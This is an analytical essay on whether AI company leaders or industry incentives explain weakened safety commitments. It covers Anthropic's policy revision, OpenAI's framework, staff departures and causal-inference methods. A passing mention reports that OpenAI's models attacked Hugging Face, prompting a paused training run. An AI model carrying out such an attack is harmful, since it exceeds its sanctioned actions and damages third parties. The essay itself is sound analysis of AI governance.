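Karnofsky's explanation passes a hoop test. If he really thought that a careful company should not stop alone, he should have said so before 2026, and he did. He helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, and METR's first post on them suggested an exception for cases in which other developers raced ahead. His later report *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* contains a similar suggestion. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and is one of the revision's strongest critics, also found Karnofsky consistent over the years, which is stronger evidence than Karnofsky's own word.

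This does not prove that his belief caused the revision. The best evidence would be the memos he wrote in February 2025 and the replies he received. Publicly, only his own recollection supports the date he gives for the start of the campaign.

If that date is right, Anthropic twice published its promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards while the adviser whose main job was the policy was arguing to remove the promise. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 of the policy both open with it. This isn't necessarily deceit, because the board had not yet agreed with him. But a reader in May 2025 could not have known that the promise was in doubt.

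Because of the campaign, Amodei's remarks about slowing down alone, which Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* mentions, are also weaker early evidence for Kaplan's explanation than they seem. The remarks came before the announcement but probably long after work on the revision had begun.

Competition also can't explain the change by itself, because Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the promise in September 2023. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that the danger of pausing alone had "not yet arisen". So the competition that mattered was what the company expected to face once its models reached the higher thresholds.

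### The critics' case and Karnofsky's replies

The critics' main complaint is that staff had described the policy as binding. In the discussion under Karnofsky's post, Habryka recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic and that he should hold the company to it. He cited a written exchange with Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. Hubinger replied that he had been making a narrower argument, that the policy made clear when Anthropic would pause. He said whether the company might later change the policy was a separate matter. Habryka compared this to a website that promises never to share private messages, changes its privacy policy a week later and then shares them.

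Another commenter added that people had chosen careers based on the promise. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in these complaints, and he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom, and he could not recall hearing such assurances in his year at the company.

The written exchange is better evidence than the recollections because anyone can check its wording. It supports Habryka's view of how a reasonable listener would have understood the policy, but it is weaker evidence about whether the leadership ever intended to pause.

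Critics also pointed to money. One noted that Dario Amodei stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic listed its shares, and that Karnofsky would benefit through his wife, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky partly answers this in his post, where he says he does not value business goals for their own sake but expects costly rules with small benefits to provoke a backlash against safety work. The dates can't show whether money influenced his view. His early support for exceptions shows that he did not invent the argument in 2026, but he was already married to Daniela Amodei when he and METR proposed these policies, so the financial interest is at least as old as the published belief.

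The third complaint concerns the power to rewrite commitments. Habryka argued that nobody has committed to pausing if they can change the commitment whenever it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic had used this power before, and when a reporter questioned an earlier change, a spokesperson pointed to the clause that lets the board approve revisions after consulting the trust, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. The article also found that the trust was behind schedule in appointing directors. Karnofsky replied that a year of hard work on the revision was hardly "anytime", and that he wanted revising to be somewhat difficult, though less so than he had found it. A critic responded that this only showed the promise had been inconvenient to revise.

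One critic accepted Karnofsky's account of the pressure but drew the opposite lesson. The critic argued that if the prospect of a pause tempted Anthropic to understate risks, the company is unfit to govern itself, and removing the pause leaves it free to release dangerous models. Karnofsky replied that he meant a psychological pressure, like the reluctance to admit a mistake, and not pressure from executives. That may be true, but executives still make the decisions. Commenting on version 2.0 under *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one reader had already warned that a chief executive has a huge incentive to approve releases because holding back might endanger the company.

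Habryka says he repeatedly told people before the revision that Anthropic could not secure its models against states and would change the requirement before it had to meet it. This prediction may be his most useful evidence because his reasoning did not depend on who ran the company. A dated copy of the prediction would support the view that the promise was likely to fail under any leader who wanted to keep the company among the leading AI developers.

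### Which parts each explanation accounts for

| What Anthropic did | Competition | Design flaws | Protecting the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped the firm promise to pause | Explains it | Explains it | Explains it |
| Kept a promise to delay when clearly ahead | Explains it | Does not | Does not, unless Anthropic never expected to be clearly ahead |
| Added Risk Reports with no automatic penalty for finding danger | Does not | Explains it | Partly, since reports cost less than delays |
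| Replaced distant security targets with achievable goals | Partly | Explains it | Explains it |
| Dropped nuclear and radiological risks | Does not | Does not | Does not |

The loss of the firm promise caused the argument, but it doesn't help in choosing among the three explanations because all of them predict it. The other changes are more informative. Competition best explains the conditions under which Anthropic would still delay, and the design flaws Karnofsky described best explain the reports and the roadmap. A desire to protect the business would explain most of the changes, but it would also explain a shorter policy with no new reports.

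A reasonable reading is that Anthropic saw it would soon have to keep a very expensive promise, with no rival or regulator likely to share the cost, and that Karnofsky shaped what replaced it. He may also have made the change happen sooner. Amodei's effect is harder to judge. Under the policy, the change had to be proposed by him and the Responsible Scaling Officer, but there is no public record of what he thought in early 2025, when his views would have been most informative.

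### Altman's statements and OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's sequence is shorter on inside evidence, but it shows how much the order matters.

| Date | Sam Altman's public position | OpenAI's framework and conduct |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Says an open letter calling for a six-month pause lacks technical nuance | No framework yet |
| 16 May 2023 | Asks a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most capable models | No framework yet |
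| 18 December 2023 | | First Preparedness Framework: no further development of models whose risk remains Critical after safeguards |
| Late January 2025 | Responds to a strong model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek by saying OpenAI will bring some releases forward | |
| 15 April 2025 | | Second version: OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards |
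| 8 May 2025 | Tells senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead | |
| August 2026 | | Another version in preparation; largest planned training run of one kind on hold |
| September 2026 | Agrees with Amodei's call for slower development | |

Altman attacked government approval at his second Senate appearance, 23 days after OpenAI published the second version of its framework, so that testimony can't be used as an earlier statement of the belief behind the revision. People still often explain the weaker framework by the contrast between his two Senate appearances, which is the best known part of this record. OpenAI did oppose a California safety bill before the revision, in August 2024, but the letter came from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who argued that such rules should be federal.

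His 2023 request for licences may be consistent with the exception for rivals, since someone who thinks only rules for everybody will work could ask for licences and still refuse to be bound alone. He also risked little by asking at the time, because an established developer could expect to get a licence. He testified under oath, but an oath adds very little credibility to a stated policy preference.

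The January 2025 remark is the most informative. It came eleven weeks before the exception and shows Altman openly changing OpenAI's schedule because of a competitor. Because it concerns the timing of releases rather than safeguards, it supports the competition explanation but doesn't establish it. In 2026 the order was reversed. OpenAI put the training run on hold after its models had attacked Hugging Face but before Altman endorsed a general slowdown. The attack therefore explains the hold better than his September statement does.

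The analyst should take every date from the policy, transcript or original post. News stories often give their own publication date, and a policy can take effect on a different day from its announcement. Comparing the full texts of each version is as important as checking dates, since a company may leave an important change out of its own summary, as Anthropic did in 2024.

### Lists of contradictions

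Critics of both companies have published long lists of contradictory statements by their leaders. The quotations are often accurate and can lead an analyst to useful documents. But the lists are poor evidence of character, because the compilers looked for contradictions and left out the statements that agreed.

Suppose 5% of any leader's statements about safety contradict something the same leader said earlier. A leader who has made 300 statements will have 15 contradictions, and one who has made 20 will have one, even though both contradict themselves at the same rate. To compare them fairly, an analyst would choose the sources in advance, such as all testimony and signed essays from a given period, and count the consistent statements too.

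The record of each pair of conflicting statements should also include their dates and the questions the leader was answering. A leader who supports licences in one year and opposes them two years later may have yielded to commercial pressure, learned something, or changed their mind about the government that would issue them. The contradiction is about equally likely in all three cases, so it can't by itself show which one occurred.

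### A stated reason does not describe another leader

Even a sincere and reliably dated reason shows only what the people in charge were thinking, not what somebody else would have done in their place. Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly, on its own, because of a policy like this. If he is right, the choice of leader made no difference to whether the old promise would have held. He knows the industry well, but this is a prediction about other people, and it makes it look as if little was lost by removing the promise.

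Karnofsky's post suggests there was a choice. He considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to invoke its exception, and only then introducing the new one. He decided against it because staff would have had to work under two incompatible plans and a last-minute change might send rivals a worse signal. But he conceded that waiting would not obviously have been wrong. Another leader who faced the same rivals and shared his doubts about pausing alone could have left the promise in place in February 2026.

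## Allow for leaders choosing their companies and strategies

A different leader would first have had to get the job at Anthropic, and nobody comes to run an AI developer by chance. Founders design the companies they lead, boards and investors pick people who suit a strategy, and staff who dislike the strategy often leave. This makes it hard to separate the effects of leadership from those of incentives. If a company is under heavy pressure to release models quickly, its leader may have created that pressure or been chosen because of it.

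### Founders who design their own companies

After leaving OpenAI, Anthropic's founders designed the company in 2021 to suit their own ideas. They made it a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh the interests of the people it affects as well as those of its stockholders, as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains. They later added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board.

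The founders also kept a good deal of power. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a single share, held by a company the seven founders own, that carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything except the trust's directors. If the founders can't reach a majority, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

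This design affects how to read the results of the stock market listing. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November and sold about 956 million new ones, which comes to roughly $79 billion before costs. The buyers can't outvote the founders. If Anthropic's breach rate stays flat over the next year, someone might conclude that public shareholders have little effect on safety, when the founders had sold the shares on terms that kept much of the pressure out. (Some could get in anyway, through staff who own shares or through the need to raise more money.)

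The founders had less choice about needing money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand before the listing. Anyone running a company at the front of the field would need outside capital on roughly that scale, unless a rich parent company paid. But the founders did choose to be at the front. Anthropic's dependence on investors therefore counts as their doing if they are compared with a founder who wanted a small research laboratory and would not have needed the money, but not if they are compared with one who also wanted to build the most capable models.

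### Boards and investors who choose the leader

Boards often replace chief executives to change strategy, so they can choose the strategy before the leader. Investors select leaders even earlier, when they decide which founders get enough money to compete. If Hermle and Leicht are right that investors won't tolerate costly safety commitments, a founder who would obviously hold back a valuable model never gets to run a leading developer, and so doesn't appear in any breach record.

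At Anthropic, the trust will probably have a large say in choosing Amodei's successor, since it elects most of the board. According to Lichtenberg, its trustees are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with a fifth seat empty. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If so, they might favour a sound manager over someone especially worried about catastrophe. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, so the founders may choose their own successors.

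### Staff who object and leave

Subordinates also choose their companies. Jacob Coxon worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he left in September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first". On his account, people with different beliefs had sorted themselves into different companies, but both companies were racing.

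Coxon gave up equity to say this, leaving Anthropic two months before any of it would have vested, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that his concern was about the future. This admission helps the company he was criticising, so it is more credible than most of what departing employees say, although he had worked there for only four months.

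The other departures of 2026 had various causes. David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, then quit because he thought the company moved from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He said the culture was broken (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026), but he did not blame his colleagues, who he thought "try to make good choices" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

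Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in July after a reorganisation that merged safety with research. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) mentions no objection from him, so his departure shouldn't count as a protest without further evidence. His predecessor had left to co-found another AI company.

People who stay may be as worried as those who leave. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's resignation by writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes former colleagues who are terrified of what they are building but expect less conscientious people to replace them if they stop. Whether people stay may depend less on how frightened they are than on whether they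 think staying helps.

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged staff who put safety first to leave the AI companies, though he accepted that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack (Bengio, 2026). He runs LawZero, a non-profit that would like to hire some of them. If many people take his advice, the companies with the largest number of safety-minded staff will lose the most potential objectors. An analyst who finds in 2027 that Anthropic's breach rate has risen faster than Meta's should check how many potential objectors have left each company before attributing the difference to Amodei or the stock market.

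People moving between companies can also create a gap in broken commitments that overstates what leaders contribute. Suppose two companies have the same number of commitments tested and each breaks 20% of them. A group of careful people then moves from the first company to the second, and the first company's rate rises to 25% while the second's falls to 15%. Observers may credit the ten-point gap to the second company's leader, but the two companies together break as many commitments as before. Anthropic's founders leaving OpenAI may have had a similar effect, because it took cautious people out of one company and put them in charge of another.

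### Chosen by one leader and inherited by the next

A feature of the company that a leader inherited can be a confounder, but one that the leader chose, and that then shaped the company's conduct, is a mediator and carries part of the leadership effect. The same feature can be a mediator for the leader who chose it and later a confounder for the successor who inherits it.

| Feature | Leader under study | Origin | Role |
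|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public-benefit form | Amodei | He and the other founders chose it | Mediator |
| Anthropic's public-benefit form and trust | Amodei's eventual successor | Inherited | Confounder |
| Google's ownership of DeepMind | Hassabis | He and his co-founders sold the company to Google in 2014 | Mediator |
| Google's ownership of DeepMind | Kavukcuoglu | Inherited | Confounder |
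| SpaceX's ownership of xAI | Musk | He controlled both companies when they merged in 2026 | Mediator |

A causal diagram makes the difference easier to see. Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

$$\text{Amodei's leadership} \rightarrow \text{corporate form} \rightarrow \text{conduct}$$

$$\text{choice of successor} \leftarrow \text{corporate form} \rightarrow \text{conduct}$$

In the first line, the leader affects the corporate form, which in turn affects the conduct. In the second, the corporate form affects both the choice of leader and the conduct, so the leader and the conduct could change together even if the successor had no effect on the conduct.

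Analysts usually adjust for a confounder, which here means comparing only companies that have the same form. That is right for estimating the successor's effect, but it would be a mistake for estimating Amodei's overall effect, because it would remove whatever he achieved by helping to choose the form.

### One gap, two explanations

An invented example shows how large this mistake can be. A company breaks 50% of its tested commitments when it is under high pressure and 10% when it is under low pressure, whoever leads it. Cautious leaders are in low-pressure positions 80% of the time, and other leaders only 20% of the time. Their average breach rates are therefore

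$$\text{cautious leaders:} \quad 0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 18\%$$

$$\text{other leaders:} \quad 0.2 \times 10\% + 0.8 \times 50\% = 42\%$$

The gap is 24 percentage points.

Suppose first that boards chose the leaders, and that boards happened to prefer cautious people at companies with patient owners but not at companies with impatient ones. If two leaders swapped jobs, each company would keep breaking promises at its old rate, so the leadership effect in this case is zero.

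Now suppose the leaders chose their positions. The cautious ones turned down impatient investors and accepted slower growth, while the others took the money. If one of the others had founded a cautious leader's company, it would have had different investors and, on average, a breach rate of 42% instead of 18%. The whole 24-point difference is a leadership effect, even though all the leaders behave the same way under the same pressure.

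If the analyst adjusts for pressure, the gap disappears in both cases, because both kinds of leader have a breach rate of 50% under high pressure and 10% under low pressure. The resulting estimate of zero is correct if boards assigned the positions, but it misses the whole effect of leadership if the leaders chose them. The analyst can't tell which happened by collecting more data on breaches, because the breach rates are identical in the two cases. The analyst has to find out how each leader got the position, from founding documents, investment terms and people who were there.

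Often both happened. Leaders' choices might account for half of the 60-point difference in how often the two groups hold low-pressure positions, or 30 points. The leadership effect would then be 30% of the 40-point difference that pressure makes, or 12 points.

### Put dates on the diagram

The analyst should date each feature of the company and compare it with the day the leader took over, to separate what the leader inherited from what the leader chose. Features that predate the leader can be confounders, while later ones may be mediators.

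As with policy revisions, the date to use is the date of the decision. A board might decide to list a company's shares, hire a chief executive who is good with investors, and complete the listing a year later. Although the listing comes after the appointment, it was not the new leader's decision.

Some later events, such as a rival's new model or a new law, are neither confounders nor mediators. They can change a company's conduct without having influenced who was already in charge, and the analyst can usually adjust for them safely unless the company brought them on itself. For example, if California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack makes OpenAI more careful, an analyst who treated the lawsuit as outside pressure would be ignoring the conduct that led to it.

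For Anthropic, the diagram would start with the founders' departure from OpenAI and the company's founding in 2021, followed by the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and the listing in November 2026. Amodei was chief executive throughout, so the corporate form, the trust and the terms of the listing all belong on paths that lead from him to the company's conduct. But he shared those decisions with six other founders. If they would have insisted on the same form under a different chief executive, the form is an effect of the founders as a group, and very little of it can be attributed to Amodei.

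### Report the total effect and the direct effect

The total effect of a leader includes everything that follows from having that person in charge, including the funding and structure the leader chooses. The direct effect is what remains when the funding and structure are the same under both leaders. Let $Y(a, m)$ be the breach rate under leader $a$ when the company is under pressure $m$, and let $m_a$ be the pressure that $a$'s own choices would produce. Then

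$$\text{total effect} = Y(a, m_a) - Y(b, m_b)$$

$$\text{direct effect at pressure } m = Y(a, m) - Y(b, m)$$

In the example above, the direct effect was zero because all leaders behaved alike under the same pressure. Suppose instead that cautious leaders break 40% of their commitments under high pressure and 8% under low pressure, while the others still break 50% and 10%. Having a cautious leader then directly reduces the breach rate by 10 percentage points under high pressure and 2 points under low pressure. If the leaders chose their positions, the total effect is 27.6 points, the difference between 42% and 14.4%. An analyst who reported only the direct effect would leave out most of the benefit.

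The direct and total effects are useful for different decisions. A company that replaces its chief executive will keep the same investors, products and legal form for a while, so its board should at first expect roughly the direct effect. An investor choosing between two founders should consider the total effect, because the founder will later choose those things.

Direct effects are also harder to estimate than they look. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a bold leader always takes money from impatient investors, and a cautious leader takes it only when a rival is about to pull ahead, which happens half the time. Companies with such investors break 60% of their commitments when a rival is about to pull ahead and 40% otherwise, whoever leads. Among these companies, those with bold leaders break 50% on average, while those with cautious leaders break 60%, because cautious leaders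 take this money only when a rival is about to pull ahead.

So a seemingly fair comparison between companies with the same kind of investors makes cautious leaders look ten points worse, even though all the leaders respond to pressure in the same way. The analyst would have to compare companies that also face the same threat from rivals. With five or six developers, there may be no such pair.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

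A critic can always suggest a confounder that the diagram leaves out and nobody measured. The useful reply is to work out how strong it would have to be to explain away the estimated effect.

Epidemiologists had this argument about smoking. In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might lead people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues replied in 1959 that smokers had about nine times the lung cancer rate of non-smokers, so a gene that explained the whole difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody had found such a gene or had much reason to expect one.

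The same reasoning applies to breaches. Suppose the analyst has established that the cautious leaders in the first example chose their positions, and so credits them with the full 24 points. A critic answers that some companies have an impatient owner who picks bold leaders and also cuts the testing budget. If such an owner adds $\gamma$ points to the breach rate, and the proportion of companies with such an owner is $\delta$ higher among those with bold leaders, these owners account for $\gamma \times \delta$ points of the gap, which must reach 24 to explain all of it.

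| Points an impatient owner adds to the breach rate | How much more common such owners must be under bold leaders |
|---|---|
| 24 | 100 percentage points |
| 30 | 80 points |
| 40 | 60 points |
| 60 | 40 points |

An owner who adds fewer than 24 points can't explain the whole gap, even if every bold leader has such an owner and no cautious leader does. The analyst can then compare this threshold with the measured effect of a known source of pressure. If the best-documented source adds only 15 points, the critic must assume a hidden influence considerably stronger than any known one. Such an influence could exist, but the critic should have to say what it is.

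Real gaps between AI developers would often fail this test. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI on the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index was only 0.38 grade points. DeepSeek's score changed by more than that between two editions, so changes in the panel and the indicators alone might explain the lead.

When the analyst doesn't know who chose what, a range is more honest than a single estimate. In the first example, the leadership effect is between 0 and 24 points, and evidence about the leaders' choices narrows the range. For example, documents showing that those choices account for at least a third of the difference in positions would raise the lower end to 8 points. The upper end assumes that boards don't tend to send cautious leaders to companies in trouble. If they do, those leaders start with a handicap, and the true effect could be larger than the 24-point gap.

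A sensitivity analysis assumes the 24-point gap isn't due to chance, but in a sample of six companies it easily could be.

### If only people willing to race reach the top

Some people also conclude from selection that leaders are interchangeable. They argue that investors finance founders who will compete, boards promote executives who will compete, and people who won't compete resign, so whoever ends up in charge will behave in much the same way. Coxon's description of two companies that hold different beliefs but are in the same race fits this argument. So does Anthropic's filing, which Mowshowitz reads as ruling out slowing its development unilaterally.

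The argument may well be right about the people who now run AI developers. But if they are all alike because of how they were selected, comparing them can't show what a different kind of person would do. Suppose, using invented figures, that every leader has a caution score from 0 to 100, and that each additional point lowers the company's breach rate by 0.4 percentage points. If the current leaders all score between 20 and 30, their breach rates will range from 42% down to 38%, a difference too small to detect in a small sample. An outsider with a score of 80 would have a rate of 18%, although it is generous to assume that the effect stays linear that far, since nobody has observed a leader with that score. In this example, swapping one current leader for another would change a company's breach rate by at most 4 percentage points, but replacing one with the outsider would cut it by more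 than half.

The choice of companies to study narrows the range further. Comparisons nearly always cover the leading developers, and a company whose leader paused for a year might no longer be among them. The sample therefore includes only the cautious leaders whose companies stayed in front. If an analyst finds that these leaders race like everyone else, that is partly because the sample excludes companies that fell behind by slowing down.

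The current leaders may not be completely alike, either, as Anthropic's and xAI's different answers to the Pentagon suggest.

Bengio makes a related case against the chief executives. He grants that shareholders, profits and the race constrain them, but argues that they don't act as if they believe what Altman told the UN Security Council, that "we have a choice in front of us". This is a fair criticism of the speech. It doesn't establish that a chief executive who acted on that belief would succeed, because outsiders can't tell whether a chief executive is unable or unwilling to slow down.

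An outsider might also find it hard to keep the job, judging by how quickly OpenAI's staff got Altman back in 2023. At Meta, Zuckerberg has enough votes to stop anyone from replacing him. At Anthropic, the trust can elect a majority of the directors, who could in principle appoint someone unlike the founders, but the founders and employees might be able to undo the appointment.

Anyone who claims that an outsider would make a company keep its promises should therefore specify who would install them and whether the investors and staff would stay. A cautious chief executive with a supportive board and three years of funding might cut breaches sharply, but the same person, appointed against the wishes of the owners and most of the staff, might not last until the next model was ready to test.
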